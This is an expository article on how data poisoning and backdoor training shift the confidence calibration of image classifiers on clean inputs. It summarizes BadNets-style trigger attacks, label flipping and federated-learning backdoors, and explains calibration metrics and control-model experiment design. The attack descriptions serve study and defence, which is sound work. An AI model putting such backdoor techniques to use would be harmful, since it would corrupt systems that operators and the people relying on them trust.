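# Calibration on Clean Inputs After Data Poisoning and Backdoor Training

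## Confidence, calibration and poisoned training

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters the data used to train a machine-learning system. The best-known kind of poisoning against classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs or emails into a fixed set of classes, plants a backdoor. The trained model handles ordinary inputs normally but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a hidden pattern appears. Research on these attacks mostly measures how often the model is right. But a classifier also attaches a probability to each answer, and other software often acts on that probability, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a person. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the rate of correct answers. Poisoned training can disturb calibration on ordinary inputs while barely changing the answers.

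### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one real number for each class, the logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function named the softmax turns them into probabilities. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, class $k$ receives

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a positive number that divides every logit. At $T = 1$, the usual setting during training, the formula is the plain softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and as $T$ grows without limit every class approaches $1/K$. A temperature close to 0 piles nearly all the probability on the class with the largest logit. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that highest probability.

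The everyday model for calibration is the weather forecast. A service that announces a 30% chance of rain is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days that carry the announcement. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning*, use this example for classifiers, and it carries over directly: of all the predictions that a calibrated classifier makes with confidence 0.8, about 80% are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

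$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A model whose confidence exceeds its accuracy is overconfident, and one whose confidence falls short of its accuracy is underconfident. The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy.

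Predictions can be calibrated without being skillful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Calibration also depends on the set of inputs, so a model may be well calibrated on one kind of photograph and poorly calibrated on another.

Networks trained on unpoisoned data can also be overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer LeNet, a 1998 design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. Overconfidence alone is therefore not a sign of an attack. Measuring the effect of poisoning requires a control model trained by the same recipe on unpoisoned data.

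### How attackers poison training

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines poisoning attacks broadly as attacks during the training stage. Some work on AI agents, such as *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also uses "poisoning" to describe an attacker planting false claims in a web page that a trained model reads. This changes the model's input at test time but not the model itself.

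The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the examples' labels but not the examples themselves. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, distinguishes random flips; targeted flips, which change a class's label to one the attacker chooses; and inverse flips, which in a ten-digit task turn 0 into 9, 1 into 8 and so on. An attacker who wants to ruin a model this way may need to flip a large share of the labels, according to NIST, and the damage usually shows up in the ordinary performance figures.

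A backdoor attack also needs a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker adds to some training examples, and a target class, which the classifier should later assign to inputs carrying the trigger. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker might put the trigger on pictures of cats and label them "dog", so that the classifier learns to connect the trigger with "dog". In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, and the attacker might put the trigger only on pictures of dogs. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) notes that dirty-label attacks are easier to catch because the examples visibly don't match their labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but NIST considers them the more realistic threat when someone other than the attacker does the labelling. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing platform, but antivirus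 software decides its label.

Federated learning gives attackers another way to poison a model. Many clients, such as phones or hospitals, each train on their own data and send only model updates to a server, which merges them into one global model. A malicious client can train on bad data or craft its update directly. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) demonstrated that a participant can replace the joint model with one that is equally accurate on the main task but produces the attacker's chosen outputs on a backdoor task. The server cannot inspect the training data, because federated learning is designed to keep them private. Lee and colleagues design malicious updates that target the model's confidence while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged.

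Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory, because poisoning requires some control over training. NIST's examples include a campaign in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, which Google kept updating on newly received mail.

The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) call it the poisoning ratio in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, and also define a separate ratio for each class. If an attacker adds a trigger to 500 of the 5,000 pictures in one class of a ten-class training set of 50,000, the poisoning rate is 1% and the ratio for that class is 10%. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

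The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from non-target classes that the model assigns to the target class. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gives a looser definition that counts every triggered test input. Under that definition, a flawless, unpoisoned classifier would score 10% on ten equally large classes, because it would correctly assign the target class's own inputs to that class.

### BadNets

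*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack, describes a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and outsources the training. The user measures the returned model's accuracy on held-out labelled data and accepts the model if its accuracy reaches a target.

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues added a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, to the bottom right corner of some training images, a spot that is always dark in the originals, and relabelled those images. They tried all 90 ways of relabelling one digit as another. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained baseline, and sometimes slightly below it. The error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels,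 never exceeded 0.09%. Poisoning a larger share of the images made the backdoor more reliable and increased the clean error, but 10% was already enough for the backdoor to work.

The next experiment used photographs of US road signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and the attack aimed to make the model classify stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs.

| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
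|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the backdoored networks would pass validation, which is fair judging by the overall averages, though the bomb sticker lowered accuracy by almost three points. The third column shows that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the class into which the attack pushed the stop signs, fell with every sticker, by between 3.6 and 12 points. There is only one network per sticker, so chance may account for part of this. Still, an average over classes can hide a larger drop in one class, and this also happens when defenders try to remove a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) reports a repair of a clean-label backdoor after which overall clean accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points and accuracy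 on the worst-affected class fell by 1.47.

Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Because that input contained the trigger, we can't infer from this result whether the network's confidence was still well calibrated on clean signs, which make up nearly all of its work. The imagined user, who checks only accuracy, would not find out.

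### Equal accuracy, different confidence

Could that user infer from unchanged accuracy that confidence is unchanged too? No, and the reason is arithmetic. Accuracy depends only on which logit is the largest. Confidence depends on by how much. Take a sign classifier that gives one photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0, and a second classifier that gives the same photograph exactly twice those values:

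| | Stop | Speed limit | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier, logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First classifier, probabilities | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Second classifier, logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Second classifier, probabilities | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |

Both classifiers predict "stop". If the second doubles the first's logits on every input, the two always predict the same class. They then have the same clean accuracy and the same attack success rate, since these metrics, the two that backdoor papers normally report, depend only on the predicted class. But if "stop" is correct for about two thirds of the photographs that receive these logits, the first classifier is calibrated on them and the second is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

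Doubling the logits is the same as setting the temperature to one half, and dividing them by a number greater than one is a common way to repair calibration. *GateDrain* (2026) examined a model whose developers had divided the logits before release, and inferred from the published outputs that the divisor was about 2.13. The division cut the calibration error from 14.757% to 2.296% and changed none of the predicted labels.

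Real training can change a network's confidence and accuracy separately. The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, the loss can still fall if the network becomes more confident in them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues followed a ResNet on CIFAR-100 through this phase, with no attacker involved. Its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose, and they concluded that the network had learned to classify better but its probabilities had become less accurate. Poisoned examples contribute to the same training loss, so they too can shift the logits of clean inputs without changing which one is largest.

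### Who acts on confidence

Calibration matters mainly because many systems use the predicted probability, not just the label, to decide whether to act on a prediction. The basic rule, which *GLiDE* (2026) sets out formally, is to automate a prediction if its confidence reaches a threshold and to defer it otherwise. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces this idea to work by Chow in 1970. Coverage is the share of cases that the rule automates, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a deferred case can be sent to a human expert or a more powerful model, or more data can be collected.

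In triage, the rule decides which inputs people review. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes the inputs it marks as uncertain to security analysts; researchers who examined 4,600 of these found 100 that attackers had deliberately manipulated. Lee and colleagues mention patient monitors that escalate only low-confidence readings to clinicians. Fallback rules are similar, but they use other sensors or computers instead of people. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should rely on its other sensors when its camera network is unsure about an obstacle. The system in *GateDrain* sends an input from the device to the cloud when the gap between the two highest probabilities is too small.

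Calibration gives such a threshold its meaning. An operator who sets it at 0.8 expects at most about one error in five among the answers that pass. Under this rule, the first classifier defers the photograph from the table, with confidence 0.665, and the second lets it through, with confidence 0.867, although both have the same two-in-three chance of being right. About a third of such answers from the second classifier would be wrong, and nobody would check them. A model that poisoning had made underconfident would instead send reviewers many cases it had classified correctly.

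An operator with a possibly poisoned model therefore needs to know which way confidence on clean inputs is likely to move, and whether flipped labels move it in the same direction as backdoors do. The answer may depend on common training choices unrelated to security, such as softening the labels slightly (label smoothing) or training on blends of two examples (mixup), which also change confidence in models trained on clean data. Routine recalibration before deployment, which fits a temperature on held-out labelled data, might erase the only visible trace that tampering left on clean inputs. However, the fitted temperature might itself be evidence of tampering if it is far from the value that a control model needs.

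## How to measure a calibration shift

Poisoning has shifted a model's calibration if the relation between its confidence and its accuracy on clean inputs differs from what honest training would have produced. An honestly trained control model provides that baseline, provided both models label the same images. Evaluators should fix the clean test set first, then train the control models, compute the same measures for every model, and compare last, because someone who has already seen the poisoned model's figures can easily settle on the test images or settings that make the shift look largest.

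### The test set

The test images must carry no trigger, and their labels must be correct. Wrong test labels make a model look more overconfident than it is. If 3% of them are wrong, a model that is 99% confident and right 99% of the time will appear to be right only about 96% of the time. Experimenters who study label flipping should therefore flip labels only in the training set.

The test images must also not be used in training or in any later adjustment of the model. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) split the ImageNet validation images into 20,000 for adjusting a classifier's confidence, 5,000 for choosing the bins and 25,000 for measuring the result. Storing every model's logits on every test image is worthwhile because all the measures below can be computed from the logits and the labels, and a reader may later want different bins.

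### Four measures

To compute the ECE, sort the $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins. In each bin $B_m$, which holds $|B_m|$ predictions, take the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The usual choice, according to *Beyond ECE* (2026), is 15 bins of equal width. The absolute value discards the direction of the error. Signed ECE keeps it:

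$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr).$$

Signed ECE omits the absolute value, so it equals accuracy minus average confidence for any choice of bins. This is because the weighted bin accuracies add up to the overall accuracy, and the weighted bin confidences add up to the average confidence. A negative value means overconfidence. Opposite errors cancel, so a model that is overconfident by 5 points on half of its predictions and underconfident by 5 points on the other half has a signed ECE of 0 but an ECE of 5%.

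*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. A reader can calculate both parts from any published ECE and signed ECE (sECE), provided both come from the same bins. The overconfident part is $(\text{ECE} - \text{sECE})/2$ and the underconfident part is $(\text{ECE} + \text{sECE})/2$. For example, an ECE of 4% with a signed ECE of −1% contains 2.5 points of overconfidence and 1.5 points of underconfidence.

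The other two common measures need no bins. Write $p_{ik}$ for the probability that the model gives to class $k$ on image $i$, and $y_i$ for the true class. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i y_i}, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(p_{ik} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The NLL is the training loss from the previous section, computed on test images. Lower is better for both. Unlike ECE, which looks only at the predicted class, the Brier score takes in the probabilities of all the classes.

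Both scores depend on skill as well as calibration. Kumar and colleagues note that the mean squared error equals the squared calibration error plus a "sharpness" term, which depends on how well the model's outputs separate right answers from wrong ones. A poisoned model with a worse Brier score may be worse calibrated or worse at the task. Another drawback of the NLL is that it has no upper limit. One image whose true class gets a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum, which raises the average over 1,000 images by 0.014. ECE has the opposite problem of not measuring skill at all, so the unvarying 30% rain forecast would score 0.

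### The same error in both directions

Suppose that a classifier labels 1,000 clean images. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.60, another 200 a confidence of 0.80 and the remaining 700 a confidence of 0.95, and in each group the share of right answers equals the confidence. The ECE is 0. Now keep every predicted label and change only the confidences, first upwards to 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99, then downwards to 0.50, 0.70 and 0.91. The gaps are 10, 10 and 4 points each time, so the ECE each time is

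$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 4 = 5.8 \text{ points}.$$

To keep the arithmetic short, the NLL and Brier score in the table treat each answer as simply right or wrong and use the confidence as the probability that the answer is right.

| | Calibrated | Confidence raised | Confidence lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Average confidence | 88.5% | 94.3% | 82.7% |
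| ECE | 0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Signed ECE | 0% | −5.8% | +5.8% |
| Brier score | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| NLL | 0.306 | 0.346 | 0.322 |

The overconfident and underconfident models have the same ECE and the same Brier score. The overconfident model has a higher NLL because the logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but a shift in either direction can raise NLL. Only the signed ECE shows whether a model will let errors through or send reviewers too many correct answers, so every reported shift needs to include its sign.

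Unsigned ECE can make an attack look like an improvement. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the attack reduced the ECE from 3.11% to 0.85%, while the NLL and the Brier score barely changed. The signed ECE went from +3.06% to −0.56%, which means the unattacked model was underconfident and the attack made it slightly overconfident.

On a two-class problem, the table's Brier score is half of what the formula above gives, because the formula counts the same error once for each class. Papers use both versions. For example, *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses the right-or-wrong version, and Lee and colleagues sum over classes.

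### Reading the two plots together

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's lie below it, and an underconfident model's lie above it. The diagram gives every bin the same prominence, however few images the bin holds. A confidence histogram above or below the diagram, on the same horizontal axis, shows what share of the images each bin holds.

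In the worked example, the overconfident model's histogram has bars of 10%, 20% and 70% at confidences 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99. The points in its reliability diagram lie 10, 10 and 4 points below the diagonal. The two 10-point gaps together contribute 3.0 points to the ECE. The 4-point gap is harder to see but contributes 2.8, because it covers 700 images. Image classifiers often make most of their predictions with confidence near 1, so a poisoned model's diagram can look almost perfect at the right-hand end even when most of the model's miscalibration comes from there.

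Lee and colleagues draw two vertical lines on each histogram, one at the average confidence and one at the accuracy. The distance between the lines is the size of the signed ECE, and the accuracy line is on the left if the model is overconfident.

Comparing a poisoned model's plots with a control's also helps to identify the cause of a calibration shift. If the histogram is the same and the reliability curve has dropped, the model has become less accurate without becoming less confident. If the histogram has moved to the right and the curve has dropped while accuracy is unchanged, the model has become more confident. If the histogram has moved but the curve is still on the diagonal, accuracy and confidence have changed together, and the model is as well calibrated as before.

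Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, show how much reliability diagrams can change while accuracy stays constant. They altered the test images rather than the training data, and drew 15-bin diagrams of a ResNet-50 before and after four kinds of attack that did not change the predicted labels. They also showed that a classifier with accuracy $q$ on $K$ classes can have an ECE of at most $1 - q/K$. It reaches this maximum when every wrong answer has confidence 1 and every right answer has the lowest possible confidence, $1/K$. The bound applies to poisoned models too. A ten-class model with 90% accuracy could have an ECE of 91%, so checking accuracy puts almost no limit on miscalibration.

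### Errors from binning and small samples

In the worked example, accuracy matched confidence exactly, which rarely happens in a real sample. In a bin of 50 images with a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy will typically be 4 or 5 points too high or too low. The ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so these errors add up, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above 0. With the confidences of the calibrated model above, a fresh sample of 1,000 images would give an ECE of about 1.3% on average, and a sample of 10,000 about 0.4%. The signed ECE avoids this problem because errors in opposite directions cancel. Its average would be 0, with a standard error of about 0.9 points for 1,000 images.

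Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this upward bias with simulated models whose true calibration error they knew. They fitted simple curves to the outputs of ten trained image classifiers and drew artificial predictions from the curves. The usual ECE was most biased when the simulated model was perfectly calibrated. They needed more than 10,000 samples to detect a miscalibration of 2% reliably, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%. The simulation behind these two figures spread the confidences evenly between 0 and 1 and used the squared version of the ECE, so the figures are only a rough guide for image classifiers. Even so, an experiment with a few hundred test images probably can't measure a shift of a few points reliably.

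Subtracting the control's ECE from the poisoned model's still gives a biased estimate, because noise inflates the better calibrated model's ECE more and so makes the shift look smaller. Suppose the control is perfectly calibrated and the poisoned model has the raised confidences of the example. On 1,000 images, the control would show an ECE of about 1.3% and the poisoned model about 5.8%, since gaps between confidence and accuracy that large are rarely reversed by chance. The measured shift would be 4.5 points instead of the true 5.8.

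Bins can also hide error. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.94 and are right 98% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 94% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 96%, so the bin adds nothing to the measured error. Kumar and colleagues proved that for any fixed set of bins there are cases in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a more realistic test, they used a standard method to adjust the confidence of a network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Its calibration error was about 0.02 when measured with 15 bins, but measuring with finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

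Too few bins hide calibration error, and too many add noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set but also depends on the model's true calibration curve, which is unknown. Equal-width bins put most of a confident model's predictions in the top bin and only a few in each of the others. In all their simulated comparisons, Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions.

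They also proposed ECE-sweep, a rule for choosing the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Researchers still use it, for example in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026). The rule assumes that a model's accuracy increases with its confidence, which is reasonable for training on clean data but risky here. If poisoning creates a group of very confident predictions on clean inputs that are often wrong, the rule may stop at a few wide bins, where averaging hides the group's errors.

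The formula above averages absolute gaps, which gives the $\ell_1$ version of ECE. The $\ell_2$ version averages the squared gaps and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Kumar and colleagues include the root in their definition, but some papers, including Chatterjee and Barber's *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), leave it out. The overconfident model in the example scores 5.8% in the $\ell_1$ version, 6.4% in the $\ell_2$ version and 0.4% without the root. The bins also differ between papers, even within one version. *Calibration without Ground Truth*, for example, uses 10 equal-width bins in its main experiments instead of the usual 15. An ECE from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for a model in another, and measuring a shift requires scoring the control with the same code.

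### Estimators that avoid bins

Chatterjee and Barber restate the result that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the $\ell_2$ error, however large the test set, unless we assume something about how smoothly the error varies with confidence. For the binned version, they show that the upward bias can grow in proportion to the number of bins divided by the number of samples.

rankECE, an alternative to binned estimates, sorts the predictions by confidence and computes a residual for each: 1 minus the confidence if the answer is right, and 0 minus the confidence if it is wrong. It multiplies each residual by the next one in the sorted list, adds up the products and divides by $n$, the number of predictions. Neighbouring predictions have almost the same confidence. If the model is calibrated there, their residuals are independent and average 0, so the products also average 0. Both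 residuals tend to be negative if the model is overconfident there and positive if it is underconfident, so the product tends to be positive in either case. On average, the result never exceeds the true squared calibration error. In tests on Amazon product reviews with four pretrained sentiment classifiers, rankECE came closer than the binned estimates to a reference value computed from 50,000 reviews. The tests did not include image classifiers. Because rankECE measures a squared error, it cannot show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

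The same paper derives a statistical test of perfect calibration from rankECE. Perfect calibration is the wrong hypothesis to test for poisoning, since the ResNet that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained on clean data would fail the test too.

The V-ECE of Berta and colleagues estimates calibration error by how much recalibration helps. It fits a correction to the model's probabilities on four fifths of the test data, measures the improvement on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. A poor correction helps less, so V-ECE tends to underestimate the error, whereas the usual ECE tends to overestimate it. Berta and colleagues tested this on 176 two-class models for tabular data, drawing new labels from known probabilities so that the true error was known. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same test points, as the usual ECE does, overestimated the $\ell_1$ error in 69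 to 98% of the draws, compared with 13 to 34% for the V-ECE variants.

Ordinary ECE is still useful. On the two-class $\ell_1$ error, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE. Estimators that reuse the test points were even better at ranking each dataset's eight models correctly, which is closer to what a comparison with a control requires. With more than two classes, V-ECE was best at both estimating the error and ranking the models. For a poisoning experiment, a sensible minimum is signed ECE and equal-mass ECE, with V-ECE as a check when there are many classes.

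### A shift confined to the target class

A backdoor moves training examples into one class, so its side effects on clean inputs may be concentrated there, as the lost accuracy on Gu and colleagues' clean speed-limit signs suggests. Class-wise ECE looks at each class separately. For class $k$, sort all test images into bins $B_{m,k}$ by the probability that the model gives to $k$, whether or not $k$ is the predicted class. In each bin, compare the share of images that really belong to $k$ with the average probability:

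$$\text{ECE}_k = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_{m,k}|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{freq}_k(B_{m,k}) - \text{prob}_k(B_{m,k})\bigr|.$$

Class-wise ECE is the average of $\text{ECE}_k$ over the $K$ classes. Kumar and colleagues define a related squared measure, the marginal calibration error, which lets the user give some classes more weight. Their example is a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, where the 10% matters even though the predicted class is "benign".

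The average over classes can hide a shift in the target class even more than the ordinary ECE does. Suppose a ten-class model labels 10,000 clean images and assigns 1,000 of them to the target class. It is overconfident by 10 points on those 1,000 and calibrated on the rest. The ordinary ECE is 1%. The target class's term, $\text{ECE}_k$, is also about 1%, because the other 9,000 images dilute it, and the average over the ten classes is at most 0.2%. Reporting the target class separately is therefore better, along with the signed gap among the images that the model assigns to that class, which here is −10 points.

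This grouping must use the predicted class, because grouping images by their true class can make even a perfectly calibrated model look badly miscalibrated. For example, a model that answers "dog" with confidence 0.8 on every image in a set of 80% dogs and 20% cats is calibrated, but its accuracy is 100% on the dogs and 0% on the cats.

Measuring calibration on a single predicted class also leaves fewer images. With 100 classes and 10,000 test images, the model assigns about 100 images to each class. At an accuracy of 80%, the signed gap for one class then has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the ECE for that class would be mostly noise. An experimenter knows the target class, but a defender who doesn't and examines all 100 classes will find about five that differ from the controls at the 5% level by chance.

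### Control models

The control must differ from the poisoned model only in the poison. Both must use the same network, data augmentation, learning rates, number of passes through the data, label smoothing, mixup and any temperature scaling after training. Training length is especially important because Guo, Pleiss and colleagues' ResNet became worse calibrated late in training without any poisoning. A control trained for less time would make poisoning look harmful to calibration even if it had no effect.

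The control should also have the same number of training examples as the poisoned model. If the attacker relabels 500 of 50,000 images, the control should train on the same 50,000 images with their original labels. If the attacker adds 500 images to a complete set, the control should get 500 extra clean ones. Relabelling removes 500 correct labels as well as adding wrong ones, so a second control, trained for the same number of steps on only the 49,500 untouched images, shows how much of the shift comes from the lost data.

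Accuracy belongs beside every calibration figure, because a change in accuracy moves the calibration figures even if the confidence doesn't move at all. Since signed ECE is accuracy minus average confidence, the shift between control and poisoned model splits exactly:

$$\Delta\,\text{sECE} = \Delta\,\text{accuracy} - \Delta\,\text{average confidence}.$$

Gu and colleagues' bomb-sticker network lost 2.9 points of clean accuracy. If its average confidence had matched the baseline's, its signed ECE would have moved by −2.9 points. That would be real overconfidence, and it would harm an operator who relies on a confidence threshold. But it would come from the lost accuracy, which an ordinary accuracy check can find.

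### Variation between seeds

Two training runs with the same data and settings produce different models because the random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. One poisoned model and one control can therefore differ in calibration for reasons unrelated to the poison. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the signed ECE of the unattacked models was −0.84 ± 1.05 points over five seeds, so even its sign was uncertain. An experimenter should train several controls and several poisoned models, and also vary the attacker's choice of training examples between runs, since some selections may do more damage than others.

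Bootstrapping the test images does not replace training with several seeds, because it captures variation from the choice of test images but not from the training run. It can show convincingly that two models differ without showing that poison is the reason. The bootstrap draws a new test set of the same size from the old one with replacement, recomputes the measure, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times to get an interval. Kumar and colleagues and *Calibration without Ground Truth* both do this, the latter with paired replicates. For two models, pairing means drawing the same images for both, so that an unusually hard draw affects both figures. *Calibration without Ground Truth* warns that for ECE and similar measures the interval may not contain the original estimate, since resampling adds noise and noise raises these measures.

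In an invented example, five control models trained with different seeds have signed ECEs of −3.1, −2.4, −3.6, −2.8 and −3.1 points, and five poisoned models have −4.2, −5.1, −4.6, −5.0 and −4.6. The averages are −3.0 and −4.7, a shift of −1.7 points towards overconfidence. The standard deviations between seeds are 0.44 and 0.36, so the standard error of the difference between the averages is $\sqrt{0.44^2/5 + 0.36^2/5} \approx 0.25$. A 95% interval for the shift, using the $t$-distribution because there are few seeds, runs from about −2.3 to −1.1. The interval excludes 0, so variation between seeds alone is unlikely to explain the shift.

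The number after the "±" in a published table may be the standard deviation between seeds or the standard error of the average, which is 2.2 times smaller for five seeds, so it is worth checking which one is reported. With few seeds, it is better to print all the values. An average can also hide runs that shifted in opposite directions, some towards overconfidence and some towards underconfidence.

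Judging a single model is harder than comparing two groups. If the controls follow a normal distribution, the five above imply that 95% of further unpoisoned models would have a signed ECE between about −4.3 and −1.7 points. The poisoned model at −4.2 falls inside that range. Although the attack's average effect is clear, this overlap makes it hard to set a threshold for detecting tampering in a single model.

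## Which direction to expect from flipped labels and from backdoors

Training on flipped labels makes a model underconfident on clean inputs if it learns the general pattern in the data, and overconfident if it memorizes the false labels one by one. Most backdoor attacks add false labels too, but only to examples that carry the trigger, so the effect on clean inputs depends on how well the model separates those examples from ordinary ones. Experiments with flipped labels fit this account fairly well, but the evidence for backdoors is indirect, and some of it conflicts with the account.

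### Averaging over false labels

Suppose an attacker picks a share $e$ of the training examples at random and gives each one a wrong label, also at random. Consider the pictures of cats, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to "cat" on them. With the standard loss, every cat labelled "cat" pushes the logit for "cat" up with a force of $1 - p$, and every cat with another label pushes it down with a force of $p$. If the model cannot tell the mislabelled cats from the others, the pushes cancel when

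$$(1 - e)(1 - p) = e\,p, \quad \text{that is, when } p = 1 - e.$$

With 20% of the labels flipped, the model becomes 80% confident on cats. It still answers "cat", because in a ten-class task each of the other nine classes gets only about 2%. On clean test images, accuracy stays at 100% and the signed ECE is +20 points. Accuracy does not fall until some false label becomes as common as the true one, which happens at $e = 90\%$ for random flips over ten classes and at 50% when an attacker relabels all the chosen cats as "dog".

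Few real tasks are as clear-cut as this one. If a control model is calibrated and has confidence $c$ on an input, averaging over random flips among $K$ classes gives

$$c\,(1 - e) + \frac{e\,(1 - c)}{K - 1}.$$

The second term is small, so confidence shrinks to roughly $1 - e$ times its former value. An overconfident control's confidence may shrink similarly, in which case flipping a few labels can improve its calibration. For example, a control with 90% accuracy and 95% confidence would drop to about 90% confidence if 5% of the labels were false.

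Flipping labels in one class mainly lowers confidence on that class. If the attacker relabels 10% of the cats as dogs and cats make up a tenth of all images, confidence should fall by about 10 points on cats but only 1 point on average over all test images.

### Memorizing false labels

A large network can also memorize each training image's label, true or false. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) works out the extreme case, in which the training set contains every possible input once, with one randomly drawn label. The loss is lowest when the network gives probability 1 to that label, so confidence is 1 everywhere and the ECE equals 1 minus the accuracy. With 20% of the labels false, accuracy is 80% and the signed ECE is −20 points, so the ECE is 20%, the same as for the model that averages.

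This extreme is unrealistic because test images are normally absent from the training set. A toy classifier illustrates the cases in between. It predicts the most common label among the $k$ training images most similar to the test image, and its confidence is the fraction of those images with that label. Assume ten classes, 20% random label flips, and that all $k$ images truly belong to the test image's class.

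| Neighbours that vote | Accuracy | Average confidence | Signed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% | −20 |
| 3 | 92% | 81% | +12 |
| Very many | 100% | 80% | +20 |

Averaging over just three labels is enough to turn strong overconfidence into underconfidence.

A neural network can be underconfident and later overconfident in the same training run. According to *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), networks first learn to predict the true classes, even for mislabelled training examples, and later memorize the wrong labels. The paper shows the same behaviour in a linear classifier on two clusters of points, where gradients from correctly labelled examples dominate early in training and those from mislabelled examples dominate later. The forces above explain this shift. At the balance point of 80%, a correctly labelled cat pushes "cat" up with a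 force of only 0.2, while a cat labelled "truck" pushes "truck" up with a force of 0.98. The features that cats share can't lower the loss any further, so the network can lower it only by learning the peculiarities of individual images. Longer training and larger networks should therefore move a model from underconfidence towards overconfidence.

### Experiments with flipped labels

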